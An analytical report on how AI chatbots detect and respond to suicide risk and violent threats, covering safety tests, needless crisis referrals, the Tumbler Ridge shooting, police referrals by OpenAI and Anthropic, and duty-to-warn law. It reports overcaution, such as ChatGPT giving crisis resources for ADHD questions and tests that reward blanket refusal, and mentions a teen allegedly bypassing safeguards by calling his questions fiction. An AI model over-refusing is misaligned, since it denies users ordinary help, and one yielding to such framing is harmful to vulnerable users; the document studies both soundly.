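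Anthropic's more recent system cards report uneven progress. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than before, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai. That change doesn't protect people who use the model through another company's app unless that company writes similar instructions. Anthropic's reported results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cover all sensitive subjects together. Opus 5 had some of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model, but its answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some sensitive contexts. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

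OpenAI's tests mainly measure whether ChatGPT produces forbidden content. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of answers without such content rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent for conversations about self-harm intent. The company chose difficult cases, so error rates in ordinary use should be much lower. But a model that refused every request would score 100 percent, much as a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score on DeepSuiMind.

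An outside test, VERA-MH, examines whole conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten users with different levels of suicide risk, some of whom only hinted at it. These simulated users had 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six clinicians and several AI judges rated whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

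The clinicians agreed well with one another (0.77 on a scale like kappa), and the main AI judge agreed with their consensus slightly better (0.81). That judge gave half of the conversations the worst rating for confirming risk, because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Only 12 percent got the worst rating because the chatbot failed to offer a specific, valid 24-hour crisis service.

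VERA-MH rates a missed risk as potentially very harmful, and a false alarm as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. This makes the test a poor guide to the burden of thousands of unnecessary questions, though the rating may be right for a single one. Only about one in seven of the clinicians' ratings indicated no suicide risk, so there were too few harmless conversations to estimate how often a chatbot raises a false alarm. The study tested how reliable the ratings are, but did not follow anyone to see whether a highly rated conversation helped. All the researchers are affiliated with Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

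### Tests of needless referral

A set of protections for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17, called ChatGPT for Teens, started in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, compares ChatGPT's answers before and after the protections started. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave some resource for 77 percent of these before the change and 74 percent afterwards. The share of answers with a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, while the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent.

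ChatGPT also gave a resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of the 30 warranted one. In this test, a resource can be a doctor as well as a hotline, so some of the 27 answers may have contained sensible advice. Even so, ChatGPT was more likely to refer someone who asked about ADHD than someone whose prompt warranted a referral. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who get many unnecessary referrals will stop reading them.

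Before the settings changed, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check on the teenager's safety. Afterwards only 13 percent did, so ChatGPT made much less use of an easy way to distinguish a crisis from a false alarm. The testers ran the two sets of prompts weeks apart, so the difference could come from a change in the underlying model rather than from the new settings.

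### One journal entry and five responses

Suppose someone pastes a transcript into a chatbot and writes, "tidy up this dictated journal entry". The sentence "I wanted to go to sleep and never wake up" appears near the end.

The chatbot could do the task, with or without a brief note about where to find support. It could also ask a question, refuse, or have the company notify somebody. The consequences of an error differ so much between these responses that no single threshold suits them all.

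The action threshold from the debate about hospital patients can be used to compare possible responses. If a response helps a person in danger *k* times as much as it harms a safe person, it is worthwhile when the probability that the person is in danger exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*). The values of *k* below are invented.

| Response | Cost if the writer is safe | Possible benefit if the writer is in danger | *k* | Threshold |
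|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a brief note | A sentence to skip | A reminder that help exists | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ask a question | An interruption | A chance to talk, and better evidence | 200 | 0.5% |
| Refuse | Lost work, perhaps a feeling of rejection | Almost none | near 0 | near 100% |
| Notify someone | Exposure of private writing, perhaps to the wrong person | Help from someone nearby | 10 | 9% |

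This example uses OpenAI's 0.15 percent as the starting probability that a user is in danger this week. If the sentence multiplies the odds by 10, the probability rises to about 1.5 percent, which justifies a note or a question but not alerting anyone. If a question were only 50 times as helpful as it is harmful, its threshold would be 2 percent and it would no longer be justified. The choice between a note and a question is therefore closer than the choice between a question and an alert.

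There is little evidence that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head. Gould and colleagues published a randomised trial with 2,342 New York high school students in 2005. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal two days later than students who had not. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts. But the people in these studies had agreed to answer questions from a researcher or clinician. The results do not show how people feel when a writing tool questions them about their diary, or whether they will use the tool again.

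The chatbot can avoid much of this problem by tidying the entry first and asking afterwards. It could ask whether the sentence describes how she feels now, which lets her say that she was writing about last winter. If she is thinking of suicide tonight, the question lets her say so without raising the subject herself.

A note burdens the user less than a question but also achieves less because, as Platformer points out, people can easily ignore a hotline message. Repetition adds to the burden. A widow who writes in her journal every evening could get Anthropic's banner each time, because the two-hour pause will have ended by the next day. Users have complained about heavy-handed safeguards, and Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that restrictions had made ChatGPT less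 useful to people without mental health problems. The complaints and Altman's statement are evidence that false alarms burden users, but they don't show how many users wanted fewer crisis messages in particular.

Refusing to correct the grammar protects hardly anyone, since the entry already exists and the writer can edit it herself. The exception is text written in preparation for suicide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) identifies her as Sophie Rottenberg, who had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A request for help with a farewell letter calls for more than editing. A chatbot can decline to polish the letter and still keep talking to the writer,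 which is quite different from ending the conversation.

### Fiction and past crises

If the writer replies that the entry belongs to a character in her novel, she is less likely to be in danger, but she may still be. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI after his suicide. They allege that he got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying that his questions were for a story. A chatbot cannot check such an explanation, and most people who give it are telling the truth.

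The best response therefore depends on what the writer asks for. A chatbot that mistakes a suicidal person's chapter for fiction gives them nothing dangerous by correcting the punctuation, but it may contribute to a death if it supplies details of a suicide method. It can accept that the chapter is fiction when editing it and still withhold those details, which the scene rarely needs. OpenAI uses a similar approach, called safe completion, in which ChatGPT refuses only the unsafe part of a request.

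Someone describing a crisis from ten years ago presents a different difficulty, because the experience is real and may be the reason she writes so well about recovery. If a chatbot responds to a story about getting better with a helpline number, it can seem to have misunderstood the story. But past suicidal behaviour raises the risk of later attempts, so the age of the crisis alone does not show that she is safe now. Asking how she is now would suit her better than a standard warning.

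A retraction is also weak evidence that a disclosure was false. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a tester posing as a 13-year-old described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then said it was all a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult. Someone who had been joking could send that message, but so could someone who was embarrassed or afraid of being found out.

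### Parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI notifies a parent about possible suicide or self-harm only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. According to an OpenAI leaflet, trained reviewers help detect these cases, and the company shares only the information needed to protect the teenager. OpenAI has since added alerts about eating disorders, and says it also alerts parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account over violent threats or acts. For adults, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let users name a trusted contact. An adult who chooses the contact in advance can leave out a violent partner, which a company could not do on its own.

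Common Sense Media tested the parental alerts with more than a dozen new accounts. Testers posing as teenagers openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent got an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay explains only part of the failure.

Two accounts that testers used for weeks each produced two alerts. One account's messages included 541 prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource, and its alerts came three hours and three days after the first disclosure of a crisis. The other's included 251 such prompts, and both of its alerts came within the hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying messages than on the severity of any one message. This is a reasonable guess, but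 two such accounts are too few to establish it.

OpenAI may have set a high threshold to avoid alarming parents needlessly, whereas Meta chose to alert them even when intent is ambiguous. But parents need to know about OpenAI's choice. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who says parents will think that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". A parent who believes this may be reassured when no alert comes, much as a low-risk label can reassure hospital staff.

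One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old called Amara, also shows why erring toward an alert is not always safer. Her mother was dead, her father was abusive, and she told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. She was clearly in danger, but the only parent OpenAI could have notified was part of that danger. Common Sense Media counts the missing alert as a failure, but a trained person who could find Amara another adult would have been better than an automatic email to her father.

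Enough human reviewers could prevent some of these mistakes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. At the assumed error rates, OpenAI would flag about 11 million out of a billion users each week. If each reviewer worked 40 hours a week and spent five minutes on each flagged user, OpenAI would need more than 23,000 reviewers. It must therefore use a much stricter threshold for human review than for showing a helpline number.

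### Lawsuits and California's SB 243

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nobody intervened. If that is true, OpenAI failed to respond to a risk its software had detected. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025.

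At the time of the Raine suit, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private, although it might refer imminent threats to other people. Axios contrasts ChatGPT with a human therapist, who would have had to report that a patient like Rottenberg was a danger to herself. But a therapist knows the patient and can assess the danger in person, while a company that reported everyone its software flagged would mostly report people who were safe.

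California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how many referrals they made, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

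The law does not require operators to notify families or the police. It favours the mildest intervention, which is sensible when most flags are wrong. But both the law and the lawsuits push companies to show more warnings, since people have much more reason to sue over a relative's death after a missed warning than over a needless banner. The number of referrals can't show whether a company has found the right balance, because a company whose chatbot gave everyone a helpline number would report the most. California could learn more by also requiring clinicians to review random samples of conversations with and without referrals, with names removed, and to report how many referrals were needless and how many people needed one but did not get it.

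## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to police by AI companies

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13 before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account for breaking its rules on violence but had not told the police.

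About two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, and people then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. After her name became public, the company discovered her second account and told the police about it.

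The software flagged this user, and somebody read the flagged material months before the attack. The dispute is about the standard of evidence that OpenAI applied next.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's reviewers now have more flexible criteria for referring accounts to police. O'Leary wrote that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

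This change should catch more dangerous people, because attackers often leave something out. More than half of the mass shooters who leaked their intentions had talked only about violence in general. But a great many people who never hurt anyone do the same. In an invented example, the old criteria lead to 20 referrals, 4 of them about people planning an attack, and the new criteria lead to 200, 10 of them about such people. The share of correct referrals falls from 20 to 5 percent, and only 6 of the 180 extra referrals, or one in 30, are correct. Anyone deciding whether to loosen a threshold needs to know the share of correct referrals among the extra cases, which is always lower than the average if the criteria work at all.

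O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the shooting. If so, the company could have used the new criteria to re-review accounts it had already banned, which might have led it to refer the Tumbler Ridge account in time. Any company that lowers its threshold could do the same, at least for its most serious recent cases.

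OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Software scans conversations using classifiers, lists of blocked terms, AI models that can reason about the text, and other tools. Trained reviewers consider what it flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is nearly the same as the old threshold, so the main change is in what reviewers accept as evidence.

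When OpenAI bans a user for violence, it still usually tells no one else. The ban stops ChatGPT from helping with an attack, but the company can no longer see what the person writes, and nobody checks on them. Schools have the same problem when they suspend a student who has made a threat and do nothing else.

OpenAI has since added some milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks to all users, whatever their age or reason for asking. This rule doesn't require predicting who is dangerous, so it can't misflag anyone, but historians and journalists lose some useful answers.

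### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI made about one referral for every five million users. The next table compares the referrals with other figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| What OpenAI counted | Number | Period |
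|---|---|---|
| Its own referrals to law enforcement | over 200 | July–September 2026 |
| Government requests for the content of conversations or files | 146 | January–June 2026 |
| Emergency requests from governments | 28 | January–June 2026 |
| Reports of suspected child sexual exploitation | 126,597 | January–June 2026 |

The figures are for different periods, and one government request may cover several accounts. Even so, OpenAI now seems to report users to the police more often than governments ask it for what users have written.

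At this rate, very few harmless people can be getting police visits because of OpenAI. Even if all 200 referrals were mistaken, the company would have wrongly referred only 0.00002 percent of its users. But most of the referrals could still be mistaken, as in any search for something this rare.

The same figure implies that the referrals must miss most murders. At the American murder rate of 4.1 per 100,000 a year, a billion people would commit roughly 10,000 murders in three months. Even if each referral had identified a different future killer, the referrals would have covered about 2 percent of those murders. Most killers presumably never tell a chatbot what they are planning, so no referral threshold could identify them all.

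Far more ChatGPT users could be disclosing violent thoughts than OpenAI refers to police. In the survey of American adults that asked about shooting someone, 3.3 percent, or nearly nine million people, had seriously thought about it in the past year. If one in a hundred of them told ChatGPT, that would be about 22,000 users every three months in the United States alone, over a hundred times the number of referrals worldwide.

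OpenAI has not published how many accounts its software flags for violence, how many of those are reviewed by people, or how many get the fuller investigation. Nor has it published how many referrals the police found baseless, how many led to an arrest or to help for the user, or how many were made in each country. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could include some of these figures. The number of attacks prevented will be much harder to establish, because if police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or the person may never have intended one.

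The public can examine very few of these cases. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article that describes a September case as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals over roughly the same period. Cases usually become public through an arrest or prosecution, so the known ones probably make referrals look more accurate than they are.

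### The people who read the flags

The process depends on a small number of reviewers. The Pulitzer Center describes one, Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Their employer, OpenAI, has also changed its priorities quickly. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

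As a rough estimate, suppose that OpenAI's software flags one weekly user in 10,000 for possible violence and that each case takes ten minutes to review. The 100,000 cases a week would occupy about 420 full-time reviewers. Over three months they would read 1.3 million cases and refer 200 to the police, or one in 6,500. Each reviewer would see a case that ended in a referral about once every six months.

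People are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Reading a conversation is a different task, and reviewers have more time to think, but they have the same reason to expect the next case to be harmless, because almost all of the previous ones were.

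A company can test how often its reviewers miss cases by mixing realistic invented ones into their queue. It could also have two reviewers read each borderline case independently. If they often disagree, whether a user is reported to the police depends partly on which reviewer reads the case.

### Two arrests in Florida

Two referrals from 2026 turned out very differently. In the first, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old financial analyst to the FBI. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, he began telling ChatGPT in March about a recent breakup. He soon threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself. He wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month.

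In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of his messages to ChatGPT, without its replies. A deputy who read them judged that they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Deputies then went to check on the woman. She told them he had kept contacting her since the breakup, by phone, text and social media, and later from numbers generated by apps. She had saved many screenshots, including some of threats.

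The screenshots matter most for judging the referral because they are evidence from outside the chat that the man had been harassing a real person, whatever he meant by his messages to ChatGPT. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Under a plea deal, he got eight years of probation, with no prison time or felony conviction on his record. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that he must wear an electronic monitor for two years.

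The man told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Nobody can know whether he would have killed her. It is also unclear when OpenAI contacted the FBI. If he set his deadline in March, as the Korean report indicates, it had passed by the time local deputies got the messages, so even a correct referral could have come too late to help.

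Anthropic reported the other user, a woman in Lee County. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest report. On 26 September she allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team reported them to the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff says she later told deputies that she uses AI like a "diary".

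Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting, a second-degree felony according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Her arraignment was set for 2 November, and Anthropic has not commented publicly. The evidence in these accounts is what she typed. They describe no victim who had saved threats and no preparation outside the chat, unlike the analyst's case. The mention of a gun was a good reason to investigate quickly, but it is still an allegation about a sentence in a chat, and many Floridians own guns.

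The charge also raises a legal problem that the stalker's case did not. Florida's law covers threats written or sent where another person can see them. Prosecutors can argue that another person could see this conversation because Anthropic's staff may review conversations. Her lawyer can reply that she thought only a machine would see it. Under *Counterman v. Colorado*, prosecutors have to show that she was at least reckless about whether others would take her words as a threat, which is hard to show if she believed she was writing a diary.

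Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, this includes harm to property and does not require the harm to be imminent. But this is only what the policy permits, and Anthropic's reviewers may well apply a stricter standard in practice.

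### Did OpenAI know enough to warn anyone?

OpenAI's software had already largely singled out the Tumbler Ridge shooter from hundreds of millions of users, so British Columbia and the victims' families do not have to argue that the company should have found that person. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes the province's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police in June 2025 and that the company's leaders did not act on the recommendation. The lawsuit relies partly on whistleblowers and on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

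The families can also point out that reporting someone to the police doesn't amount to arresting them. OpenAI could see only the user's conversations, but the police could have checked whether she had access to guns, whether anyone had complained about her before, and whether her family or school was worried. Threat assessment teams rely on this kind of evidence, which a company can't gather. Requiring the conversation alone to prove an imminent plan before a company reports a user is therefore too strict a standard.

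People worried about privacy reply that the same argument would justify reporting a huge number of harmless users. If OpenAI banned 10,000 people a year for violent content and one of them went on to kill, reporting them all would mean 9,999 needless reports. By the action threshold used for hospital patients, reporting them all would be worthwhile only if missing the attack were at least 9,999 times as bad as a needless report. If the police would prevent only one such attack in ten, an attack would have to be about 100,000 times as bad as a needless report.

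Whether that is plausible depends on what the police do. A records check that the user never hears about does very little harm, and eight deaths could easily be worse than 100,000 such checks. Armed officers at the door, a night in a cell or a forced psychiatric examination do much more harm. The harm also depends on where the user lives. In Florida, the message can be a felony, so a report meant to get someone checked can end in a prosecution. Some of ChatGPT's billion users live in countries where the police treat angry words about an official as a political crime, so a reporting threshold that is reasonable for British Columbia could be dangerous there.

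Mason Marks warned that people who fear a police visit may stop talking openly on Facebook, and his warning applies to chatbots too. Someone who is furious with a former partner may be safer telling a chatbot that tries to calm them down than telling no one. No one seems to have measured how often this happens, or how many users have stopped confiding in chatbots since these arrests.

A report also might not have stopped the attack, which came eight months after the ban. Police might have visited the user in June, found no immediate danger and closed the file. The threat assessment team that interviewed the boy on the school bus and searched his home rated him low-risk before he shot two people. But a report would at least have given the police a record to connect with anything they learned later.

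### Hindsight bias

The decision of June 2025 is hard to judge fairly now that everybody knows what happened in February 2026. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

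In a 1996 study, Susan and Gary LaBine tested the same effect in a situation much closer to this one. They asked people to judge how a therapist had handled a potentially dangerous patient. Participants who read that the patient later became violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent than those who read that he did not, although the therapist had done the same things in both cases. Any jury in the Tumbler Ridge cases will also know that violence followed.

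If safety staff did recommend calling the police in June 2025, they did so without knowing the outcome, so hindsight bias can't explain their recommendation or show that OpenAI was right not to follow it. To judge how strong the warning was, one would still need to know how many other users staff recommended reporting that month. If there were only three, the leaders ignored a rare and specific warning, but if there were three hundred, the recommendation would be much weaker evidence about this user.

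OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account to police is more vulnerable to hindsight bias, because the company made it after the shooting. Reviewers who know that an account belonged to a mass killer will find it alarming under almost any criteria.

A court or regulator could test both claims by mixing the flagged conversations from June 2025 with those of several hundred other users banned for violence around the same time, and removing the names. Experts who had not seen or read about the Tumbler Ridge conversations would then decide which users to report under the old criteria and under the new ones. If they picked this account and few others, the families would have a very strong case. If they picked it along with half of the rest, or did not pick it at all, the warning was much less clear than it looks now. Such experts may be difficult to find in Canada because the conversations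 were in the news.

### The lawsuits and the privacy inquiry

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province wants damages for the costs of the attack, including the cost of a new school to replace the one it is demolishing. It also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. According to the lawsuit, Altman has apologised for the failure to contact the police. The province's attorney general says the company has not taken meaningful steps since. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remains committed to working with governments and the police.

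More than 30 relatives and survivors have sued separately in California. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that 30 of these suits arrived at about the same time. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University, after prosecutors reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

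These cases all allege that OpenAI should have stopped a user or should not have helped one. People it wrongly reported would find it much harder to sue, because the company can say that it acted in good faith and that the police decided what to do. They may not even know who reported them. Users can appeal a ban, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit. The legal pressure is therefore mostly to report more people.

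The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* that the office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner first asked OpenAI about its policies and its interactions with the shooter. When the company did not comply, the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

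The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether this was appropriate, including whether the responses could influence behaviour. It will probably not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police. But the documents could show how ChatGPT responded to the user, which matters because a chatbot that encourages violent thinking contributes to the danger it is supposed to detect.

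### Therapists, companies and the duty to warn

People who think AI companies should have to report threats often compare the companies with therapists. The comparison goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

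California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The state later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

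The duty to warn rests on a relationship that a chatbot company mostly lacks. A therapist has met the patient, knows their history, and can ask what they meant or arrange another appointment, whereas an OpenAI reviewer reads some text by a stranger and moves on to the next case. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, so even a cautious one will rarely need to warn anybody, but the same duty would cover a billion ChatGPT users.

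An AI company has some advantages over a therapist. It may hold months of a user's messages, written more frankly than anything the user would say aloud, and its chatbot can ask follow-up questions at any hour. The company also chose to build a product that invites people to confide in it. A court could reasonably conclude that the company therefore has some duty, even if it is narrower than a therapist's.

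The analyst's case closely resembles *Tarasoff*, because he had named a particular woman and the police could go and see her. It is less clear whether the Tumbler Ridge conversations pointed to anyone who could have been warned. A duty limited to threats of violence would also miss other harm to identifiable people. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false, clinical-sounding reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients.

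Canadian law treats warnings about violence as exceptions to confidentiality. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist hired by a man's lawyer to reveal the man's plans to attack more women. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. It held that an urgent threat could be imminent even if the person vowed to carry it out years later, so an attack eight months away could count. The ruling permits a warning but did not settle when someone has a duty to give one.

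American law already requires online companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation, which is why OpenAI made more than 126,000 such reports in six months. This law is a poor model for reporting threats. Images of child abuse are illegal in themselves, so a reviewer only has to recognise them, and software can match many of them to known files. But a reviewer who reads a threat has to judge what the writer will do. If a law punished companies for every threat they failed to report, they would have good reason to send the police thousands of ambiguous conversations.

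British Columbia is in effect asking a court to create a reporting duty for one company. For now, the Canadian government is relying on OpenAI's promises to set up a direct line to the Canadian police, keep strengthening its referral criteria with the government and outside experts, and work on transparency about its reports. A law could define the evidence that requires a report, protect companies that reasonably decide not to report, and direct reports to a specialist team that can check records before sending anyone to a person's home. It should also require the police to tell the company and the regulator what they found after each report, because otherwise neither can tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.
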